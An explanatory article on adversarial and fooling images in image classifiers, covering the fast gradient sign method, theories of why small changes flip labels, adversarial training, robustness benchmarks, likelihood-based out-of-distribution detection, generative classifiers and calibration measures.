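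In a deep network, the attacker uses slopes in place of the weights. Backpropagation supplies them by computing how the loss L would respond to a change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method does this once and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Changing the pixel values by about one brightness level in an ordinary image file (ε = 0.007) made it label the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. When given only the change, GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, not "gibbon".

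Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used a much larger ε of 0.25 on MNIST, a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable. They tested a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those errors. A single-layer softmax classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. Combining twelve maxout networks barely helped. Changes aimed at the whole group caused errors on 91.1% of the digits.

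Two further results fit the linear account. As ε grew, the logits followed nearly straight lines and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range, so adversarial examples fill broad regions and are not rare. When the maxout network and the single-layer classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. This suggests the deep network had learned something close to the linear classifier's weights, which would explain why one attack works on several networks.

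By this formula, larger images are more vulnerable only if m doesn't fall enough to offset the rise in n. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples n, but if training then produces weights a quarter of the size, εmn is unchanged. The blog post's linear ImageNet classifiers show how much the weights matter. One with only a weak penalty on large weights labelled 2.8% of photographs correctly, and invisible changes could make it 100% confident in a wrong class. Another, with smoother, smaller weights, could be fooled only by visible changes, but its accuracy was just 1.6%. Linearity explains how tiny changes can add up, but not why training produces weights that make this so easy.

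### Patterns that people don't use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) suggested that small changes can flip the label because ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts it, including patterns that people don't notice and that a tiny change can reverse.

An invented example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose a small photograph has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. In pictures of ships each value is on average 0.003 above mid-grey, and in pictures of cats 0.003 below, with independent random variation of 0.1. A single value gives the right label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 3,072 gives it 95% of the time. Shifting every value by 0.006 towards the other class, about one and a half brightness levels, gives a typical ship the same average as a typical cat and reduces the accuracy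 of the averaging rule to 5%.

To find out whether real classifiers use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class for it.
2. They used an ordinary trained network to compute a small change that made the network assign the new class.
3. They stored the altered photograph with the new class as its label.
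4. They trained a fresh network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

With new classes picked at random, the fresh network labelled 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all images of a class received the same new label, as if all dogs became "cat". Relying on the visible shapes would then give the wrong answer, yet the network was still right 43.7% of the time. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information that also holds for real photographs. Gabriel Goh found that some visible information leaks into the random version and accounts for a small part of its accuracy, which is why the harsher version matters.

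If this account is right, networks that learn the same fragile patterns should be fooled by the same attacks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a dataset made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when they were trained normally instead. This result fits the prediction, though five designs is a small sample.

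Fragile patterns can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, because Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether the patterns should be called features. They made one set of images that kept only what an ordinary classifier responds to, and another that kept only what an attack-resistant classifier responds to. They then trained networks on each set, using labels and three methods that don't need labels, including diffusion, and measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, the attack-resistant classifier's set gave at least 79% of the accuracy that normal images gave with every method, while the ordinary classifier's set gave as little as 31%. Li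 and colleagues compare the fragile patterns to a hidden mark added to every picture of a class, which is useful only for labelling.

This casts more doubt on the word "features" than on the explanation. Training rewards a classifier only for labelling, so we should expect it to learn patterns that help only with labelling.

### Many dimensions, or too few examples

Another explanation is geometric. Suppose images were points in n dimensions, with each of the n values following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The typical distance from the centre is √n, or 388 for an image with 150,528 values. By a classical theorem, if a classifier is wrong on 1% of such points, at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. That is 0.6% of the typical distance from the centre. For half of the points to be at least 10 away from any error, the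 error rate would have to be below about 10⁻²³.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues developed an argument of this kind in 2018. It predicts that every classifier with a normal error rate has errors close to most inputs, however it was trained. Their theorem assumes that inputs fill the space of possible images evenly, which photographs don't. It also concerns errors on naturally occurring points, which don't include a panda image with carefully chosen noise added. Geometry alone also doesn't explain why two networks give the same wrong label.

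A shortage of data could also be responsible. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that a training set large enough for high accuracy may be too small for resistance to attack. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 10,000 inputs each average +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with random variation of 1. A simple classifier weights each input by its average in the first class's training examples, and an attacker may change each input by 0.06.

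| Training examples | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.99% | 37% |
| Unlimited | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With 25 examples, each weight is off by about 0.2, which is twice its correct value. These errors mostly cancel on normal inputs, but an attacker can make them all add up.

More data helps somewhat, as it should if this were the main cause. Two of the most attack-resistant CIFAR-10 networks of 2023 were trained with an extra 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as in the original training set, but still got only about 71% right under attack. Even unlimited data might not remove the problem, because the patterns the fresh network learned from the mislabelled photographs also worked on new photographs. They were therefore not accidents of a small sample, and would still help an ordinary classifier label images correctly.

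In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 training image with a version that kept only what an attack-resistant network responds to. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly resistant network, although the number of pixels and the number of images had not changed. That would mean that neither number alone determines how resistant a network is. But Li and colleagues found only limited resistance when they tested such a network with stronger attacks, so the experiment supports a weaker conclusion than it first seemed to.

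### Features that share the same neurons

More recent work looks inside the network. A layer can represent a feature, such as "wheel" or "fur", as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. If there are more features than neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. If feature i has activity a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, the reading of feature j is

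$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

Interference is the total amount that other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on normal images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 200 features each overlap with "wheel" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 1.0 to the reading for "wheel". This is the same calculation as εmn, applied to features inside the network.

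In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial examples can arise because classes share hidden units. They used small artificial networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks worked when the layer had fewer units than classes, so that classes had to share them.

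This account also implies that an attack designed for one pattern of overlaps should work only on networks with a similar pattern. When the inputs were independent of each other, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When some classes in the data strongly tended to be active together, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

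Stevinson and colleagues also calculated the best direction of attack from the overlaps. A gradient search found attacks that closely matched it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network was linear, and in a linear network their formula gives the slope that a gradient search follows.

Results from image classifiers are mixed. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer and checked whether overlaps between classes predicted how an attack affected classes it didn't target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of two units but only 0.16 with ten. The two-unit network was a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 58.7% against 89.3%. Without the narrow layer, a strong penalty on large weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, apparently because it made the network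 use fewer dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and consider superposition a possible primary cause. In small networks that squeezed 100 features through 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition. They trained a separate network to break the ResNet's activity down into individual features, and it did this more accurately for attack-resistant versions, which they take as an indirect sign of less superposition. They could not test whether reducing superposition in a full-sized classifier makes it harder to attack because, they say, no method for reducing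 it exists.

The competing explanations for why small changes flip the label are partly compatible. Nearly all of them involve small effects that add up, and a network could well store a fragile pattern from the data in a way that overlaps heavily with other patterns. None of the explanations yet predicts how vulnerable a given full-sized classifier will be.

### Training on adversarial examples

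Adversarial training does not depend on knowing the cause. It replaces the usual loss with the worst loss that an attacker could produce within the limit:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. For each batch of images, the training program first searches for the most damaging change. It usually takes several small steps that raise the loss and pulls any value that goes beyond ε back to the limit. Then it adjusts the weights as usual, using the altered images and their correct labels. Each step of the search costs about as much computing as an ordinary round of training, so a ten-step search makes training about eleven times as expensive.

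Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained networks on normal and altered images, weighted equally, and used a single-step method that took less computation to alter the images. On MNIST, this reduced a maxout network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as would be expected if the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on normal digits, and in a larger version of the network the error rate on them fell from 1.14% to 0.78%.

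Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on photographs. If an attacker can shift each value by 0.006, the ship-and-cat rule becomes useless, so the network has to stop using a pattern that is right 95% of the time on normal pictures. This loss can be avoided in some problems. Ilyas and colleagues describe one in which some classifiers are perfectly accurate and perfectly resistant, but only adversarial training finds them.

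### Robustness scores in 2026

The main leaderboard, RobustBench, tests networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly after all four. A fixed set of strong attacks is necessary because some defences only make gradients useless to an attacker, which defeats simple attacks without removing the errors.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 attack-resistant networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. These are the most robust networks on three benchmarks, next to the most accurate ordinary classifier for the same images:

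| Images | Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy on normal images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

These were the top scores listed in July 2026, but the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better scores may exist elsewhere.

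The last column overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers often have a different design. Attack-resistant networks scored an average of 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of these comparisons. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points, based on just ten networks. The average accuracy of attack-resistant ImageNet networks on normal photographs rose from 62.6% for those from 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

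Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might find more errors. It also applies only to the kind and size of change tested, so it is weak evidence of how a network handles rotated pictures, fog or larger changes. Even changes of at most four brightness levels out of 255 make the best ImageNet network on the list misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right.

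## Whether a model of the images themselves is harder to fool

In 2015 Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model with access to p(x), the probability of the image itself, could discount a confident label on an improbable image. The idea goes back at least to 1994, when Christopher Bishop proposed using a model of the inputs to decide when to trust a network's answer. Generative models that could handle small colour photographs appeared a few years after the 2015 paper, and the first tests counted against the proposal.

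### House numbers that score better than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, mainly tested Glow, a type of model called a flow. A flow turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers f(x) through reversible steps, and training makes those numbers follow a bell curve. Its likelihood has an exact formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

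The first term is the log-probability of the list under the bell curve, and the second measures how much f stretches the space around x. Strictly, p(x) is a probability density. Dividing −log₂ p(x) by the number of colour values gives bits per value, and fewer bits mean a more probable image.

Glow trained on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, needed 3.46 bits per value for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers. Over an image's 3,072 values, house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits, even though the model had not been trained on them. Glow trained on pictures of clothing needed 2.96 bits per value for clothing and 1.83 for MNIST digits. Models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet also needed fewer bits for house numbers than for the kind of images they were trained on.

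The problem also appeared in a network that predicts images pixel by pixel and in a variational autoencoder, which describes each image with a short code and reconstructs it. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. But the effect runs in one direction only, since Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 model assigned the highest likelihood to images of a single flat colour, at 0.59 bits per value.

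### Why simple images score well

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, which was much higher for house numbers. They then built a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, but it still gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. They attributed this to house numbers having about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but varying less around them.

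Data that vary less than the training data can receive a higher likelihood. Suppose a model fits a colour value with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1. For data with the same average and a variance of s², the average log-density is a constant minus s²/2. Data with a standard deviation of 0.5 therefore score 0.54 bits per value better than the training data, or about 1,660 bits better over 3,072 values. As this predicts, fading images towards mid-grey raised their likelihood.

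Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argued that image complexity explains the likelihoods instead. They measured complexity by the size of the image file after lossless compression, such as PNG. Across their datasets, the correlation between file size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. In one experiment they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and likelihood rose steadily. This doesn't distinguish the effect of complexity from that of variance, because averaging also pulls the values towards mid-grey. Drawings on a black background are better evidence, because they had some of the highest likelihoods and the variance argument doesn't cover them, since their average colours are far from those of CIFAR-10.

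Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the number of bits the model needs, both per colour value:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

This treats the compressor as a general model of images. An image is suspicious if the specialised model doesn't give it a much higher probability than the general one does. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the table shows how often a score ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random training image. Guessing would give 50%.

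| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 2.4% | 100% |
| MNIST digits | 0.1% | 100% |
| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 62.1% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |

The correction works best on simple images, where likelihood does worst. With a different generative model, the score for CIFAR-100 was only 53.5%.

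Jie Ren and colleagues proposed another correction in 2019. They argued that the background, such as the black area around a digit, dominates the likelihood. If background and object are roughly independent, log p(x) is the sum of a term for each. A second model, trained on randomly damaged copies of the images, should learn the background but not the object, so subtracting its log-likelihood leaves mostly the object's term. Serrà and colleagues counter that this works only if both models capture the background equally well.

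### Probable images and typical images

The models that assigned higher probability to house numbers never generated any. Something similar happens with a biased coin. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Yet nobody will ever see it, because there are vastly more sequences with about 600 heads. Likewise, a flat grey image may be more probable than any given photograph but too rare to turn up in a sample.

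Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore looked for likelihoods that were unusually high as well as unusually low. Their test accepts a group of M images if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; H\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images. They set ε so that the test would wrongly reject about 1% of groups of familiar images.

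With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of pairs of house-number images and every group of ten. But the test has little power on small groups, and a fooling image can come by itself. The test also fails when the unfamiliar images have the same likelihoods as the training images. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same range of likelihoods as faces. A pixel-by-pixel model trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same range as clothing, and the test rejected only 1% of groups of 25 letters.

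### A better model can be a worse detector

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes the more basic objection that whether x comes from somewhere else depends on the ratio p(x|elsewhere)/p(x), not on p(x) alone. Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks a random unfamiliar value as stranger than a random familiar one 85.5% of the time. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far below zero does so 92.1% of the time, because it ranks larger values as stranger and the unfamiliar values in this example tend to be larger.

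Density also depends on how we record the data. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every level has the same density. If we record the square of the brightness instead, the density at an original brightness of 0.1 becomes nine times the density at 0.9, although the images are the same.

The same paper reports this conflict in real features. When bell curves fitted to a ResNet-50's features for ImageNet photographs were deliberately made to fit less well, detection steadily improved.

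Better generators have not removed the problem either. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 still rated house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still started from this paradox.

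Ding and colleagues got much better results by modelling a trained network's features instead of pixels. Using features from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, their diffusion model reached an average detection score of 93.2% on four collections of unfamiliar images. With features from another network, it reached only 63.8%. Simply measuring the distance to nearby training features gave 93.1% and 66.6% for the same two networks, so the scores depended mostly on the features, not the density model. This approach also inherits the network's weaknesses, such as metamers, which are images whose features nearly match those of a real photograph.

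### Choosing the label that best explains the image

A generative classifier uses its model of images to pick the label, instead of checking the answer of an ordinary classifier. It learns p(x|y), the probability of the image given each label, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x|c)\,p(c)}$$

If all labels are equally common, the answer is the label that makes the image most probable. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues did this with diffusion models, which learn to estimate the noise in a picture. Their models also receive a label. To classify an image, the program works as follows:

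1. It draws random noise and a random step number, and mixes the noise into the image.
2. For each candidate label, the network estimates the noise on the assumption that the label is right.
3. It repeats this with about 100 samples of noise and averages the squared error for each label.
4. It picks the label with the smallest average error.

The denoising error is a proxy for −log p(x|y), up to a constant and a weighting of the steps. If the picture shows a cat, the label "cat" should help the network distinguish the noise from the fur.

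Li and colleagues tested three other image tasks besides the land birds and water birds. Depending on the task, "harder images" are those from the group classified least accurately, from a new hospital, or from the region classified least accurately in a later period.

| Task | Ordinary, familiar images | Generative, familiar images | Ordinary, harder images | Generative, harder images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
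| Blond hair or not | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Microscope slides | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |

The gain on hair colour is less impressive than it looks, because rebalancing the training data raised an ordinary classifier's score on the same group to 68.9%.

On hair colour, the generative classifier was about 90% accurate while the images it generated still had obvious flaws. But modelling the input isn't enough by itself. When Li and colleagues trained a discriminative text classifier to model the comments as well as label them, its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately stayed about the same, at 35.4% compared with 35.7%. A generative classifier of the same size, which used its model of the text to choose the label, reached 61.4%.

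The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which Li and colleagues call impractically high. With two classes, each image takes 200 runs of a network with 395 million weights, whereas a ResNet-50, with 26 million weights, needs one run. Their procedure for many classes tries 100 noise samples per class and 400 more for each of the top five. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that would take 102,000 runs per photograph.

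In 2023 some of the same researchers had shown that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet could compete with ordinary classifiers. It also did better on a set of difficult photographs than its accuracy on normal ones would predict. Other groups have reported that generative classifiers resist adversarial examples better than ordinary ones. But according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the networks that do well on the RobustBench leaderboard rely on adversarial training.

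### Where Bayes' rule loses p(x)

Bayes' rule divides by p(x), which leaves only the comparison between labels. A generative classifier can therefore be 99.9% confident that static is a cat, as in the earlier example, where the probabilities were 10⁻⁹ for "cat" and 10⁻¹² for "dog".

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, noticed this when they built a generative classifier partly in response to fooling images. They trained one variational autoencoder per digit and searched each for the code that best reproduced the input. Then they added a small constant η to every class's score:

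$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\right)}$$

Here ℓ_y(x) is an estimate of log p(x|y), and α adjusts the scale. With α = 1 and η = 10⁻⁶, confidence that the static is a "cat" drops to 50%, while confidence for a photograph with probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ is still 99.8%. Low probability under every class now lowers confidence, which is very nearly what Nguyen and colleagues proposed. Adding the constant to an ordinary convolutional network did not help with unrecognisable images.

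The digit model also resisted small changes well. Its score for each class depends on the distance between the input and the best reconstruction, so a small change to the input can only change the score a little. Most of the altered digits that fooled it looked to people like something between two digits. However, to classify each image, the model had to try 8,000 random codes per class, followed by 50 steps of refinement. It was also tested on MNIST, the easiest of the usual test sets.

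### Reading p(x) from an ordinary classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that a classifier's logits can define p(x) without any change to the network. If f_y(x) is the logit of class y, then

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

where Z is an unknown constant that makes the total probability 1. Adding 100 to all the logits for one image, which softmax ignores, multiplies this p(x) by e¹⁰⁰. Ordinary training never uses that freedom. Grathwohl and colleagues used it by adding a second goal, which raises p(x) on real images and lowers it on images the network itself rates as probable. To find those, the program starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises p(x), with a little fresh noise at each step. The search resembles the hunt for fooling images, except that it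 runs throughout training.

Their network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 93.6% for the same design with ordinary training. It could also generate images, and its calibration on CIFAR-100 was nearly perfect. Its p(x) no longer preferred house numbers, as these detection scores show:

| Score, after training on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
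| p(x) from Glow | 5% | 55% | 57% |
| p(x) from the combined network | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Softmax confidence of the combined network | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier | 93% | 85% | 62% |

So even when p(x) was generally lower for unfamiliar images, it detected them less well than the same network's softmax confidence. This weakens the case for the 2015 proposal, which relied on p(x) to correct that confidence.

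### Running a classifier backwards

A classifier that has learned only the boundaries between classes should be a poor source of pictures. Nguyen and colleagues also tested this, starting from the average ImageNet image with a little noise and using backpropagation to change the pixels until AlexNet was 99.99% confident in a chosen class. The results were mostly unrecognisable. A penalty on large pixel values made them more recognisable, at slightly lower confidence, and earlier work with such a penalty had produced dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. AlexNet had therefore learned something about what its classes look like, but the images showed this more clearly with the penalty.

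Adversarially trained classifiers need much less help to generate images. Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, credit Shibani Santurkar and colleagues with generating images from them. Grathwohl and colleagues add that such classifiers can fill in missing parts of a picture or turn an object of one class into another. Because these networks ignore many patterns that people can't see, a search that changes an image to raise a class's score has to add features that people recognise.

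The 2025 paper *Your Classifier Can Do More* describes the same change in terms of the network's implied density, p(x): adversarial training moves altered images from low-density regions into the high-density region around real images.

A network that can draw a convincing dog can still accept images that aren't dogs. Schott and colleagues found that they could easily make unrecognisable images that the best-known adversarially trained MNIST network labelled as digits with high certainty. A search that follows the slope of the network's score from one starting image may end at a recognisable picture, even though meaningless images elsewhere score just as high.

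### How the 2015 proposal would fare

Whether a model of the images themselves is harder to fool depends on the kind of fooling image. A likelihood test will almost certainly catch static. Uniformly random values carry 8 bits each, so no model can encode them with fewer bits on average, while Glow needed about 3.5 bits per value for CIFAR-10 photographs. If an evolutionary search starts from static and changes only some of the pixels, most of that gap remains.

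The link between simplicity and likelihood suggests, however, that a plain density model would rate the regular patterns and the nearly black images above real photographs. Gupta and colleagues changed at most about 4% of the pixels in their black images, so a compressor could record the position and level of every change in under 0.6 bits per colour value. If the model did rate such images higher, discounting improbable images would do nothing, or even make things worse. The complexity correction should do better, since it caught every flat-colour image.

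A model of p(x) would also fail to detect small changes to real photographs. A photograph of a panda altered by one brightness level is still an ordinary picture of a panda, so its p(x) should hardly change.

Nguyen and colleagues' test would be to evolve images against a model that uses p(x). The likelihood experiments on photographs didn't do this, because they used existing collections of images that nobody had optimised against the density model. An attacker who knows how the model uses p(x) can keep only the changes that raise the label's confidence without making the image too improbable. Starting from a flat colour would leave plenty of room for such changes, because its p(x) would start high. Schott and colleagues' digit model is closest to the original proposal, but its success on small black-and-white digits is weak evidence about photographs, where p(x) is much harder to model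 and simple images already get too high a score.

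## Detecting and reducing confident errors

Most practical methods for dealing with confident errors don't model the images themselves. They use an ordinary classifier's logits and features, or change how it trains. They pursue three different goals:

- Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy on familiar images, averaged over many answers.
- Error detection means separating the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones.
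- Out-of-distribution detection means spotting inputs that belong to none of the listed classes.

A method can improve calibration but get worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used the softmax outputs of a ResNet, which labelled 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, to estimate the probability that each answer was wrong. Adding a second signal, the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class, reduced the calibration error of these estimates from 2.6% to 1.9%. But a random wrong answer then received a higher estimated probability of error than a random right one only 88.1% of the time, down from 92.4%. The gain in calibration is small enough to be chance. The loss in ranking is too large for the choice of test images to explain, although Gogulapati trained only one network.

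The second measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 99%, 95% and 80%, and two wrong ones have 90% and 60%. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 83%. Assigning confidences at random would give 50% on average. Halving all five confidences would change the calibration but not the AUROC, which depends only on their order.

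### Calibration and temperature

For N answers sorted into confidence bins, with n_b answers in bin b, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

The best-known way to reduce it is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

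For a classifier with logits of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", this gives:

| Temperature T | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 (no change) | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 29.2% | 22.7% |

The network answers "cat" at every temperature T. The chosen T is the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images that the network did not train on. Guo and colleagues made the method popular in 2017, when they found that adjusting this single number worked about as well as more complicated corrections, and often better.

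Recent networks vary a lot in how much correction they need. Gogulapati's ResNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. On a separate set of 1,000 images, its average confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy was 92.4%. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured seven network designs on four datasets. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer.

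| Images | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1–95.1% | 0.8–1.8% |
| Natural and urban scenes | 91.1–93.2% | 1.4–3.6% |
| STL-10, larger photographs in ten classes | 94.5–98.2% | 2.2–8.1% |
| Retinal scans | 57.1–65.6% | 11.5–16.7% |

The photographs in the third row were the easiest to label, but calibration on them was worse than on CIFAR-10. The networks probably did badly on the retinal scans partly because the training and test sets differ. Only 8% of the training scans show drusen (deposits under the retina), compared with a quarter of the test scans. One network recognised only 12% of the scans with drusen.

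A classifier can also have a high ECE because it is underconfident. When Kalita and Singh trained a last layer for only 50 steps, the resulting classifier was right 79.3% of the time, but its average confidence was 25.5%.

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, studied how to stop people from using a classifier's output probabilities to copy it. Their networks had a median confidence above 99.999% on CIFAR-10 and of 99.4% on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was about 71%. The CIFAR-100 networks could still be well calibrated if the less confident half of their answers were right about 43% of the time, so the median alone doesn't prove miscalibration. But dividing the logits by 4 lowered the CIFAR-100 median to 42% without changing any predicted labels, so a raw confidence percentage means little until someone has checked it against accuracy.

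Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every image. When Kalita and Singh tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs with added noise, average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than accuracy. A temperature high enough to correct this would probably make the networks underconfident on clean photographs.

Temperature scaling also doesn't help much with finding individual mistakes. With two classes, changing the temperature T never changes how the images rank by confidence. With more classes, a few images can swap places, but in Kalita and Singh's tests the average AUROC for detecting errors was 87.6% both before and after scaling.

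### Three scores from the same logits

A detector computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest scores need only the logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k p_k \qquad \text{highest logit} = \max_k z_k \qquad \text{energy} = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar image. Energy equals −ln p(x) plus a constant, where p(x) is the probability density that Grathwohl and colleagues derive from a classifier's logits. Unlike softmax confidence, the highest logit and the energy depend on the overall level of the logits, so adding 10 to every logit raises the highest logit by 10 and lowers the energy by 10.

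Energy scores did no better than softmax confidence when Kalita and Singh tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks on unfamiliar images. For house numbers, the AUROC was 89.0% with softmax confidence and 88.9% with energy. For CIFAR-100 photographs, it was 85.3% with both.

The overall level of the logits can be misleading when used to catch mistakes on familiar classes. If an image's logits are 12, 11.9 and 0, two labels are nearly tied and the classifier's confidence is 52.5%. Logits of 6, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 99.5%. But the first image has an energy of −12.6 and the second −6.0, so a threshold that rejects high-energy images would reject the second image before the first.

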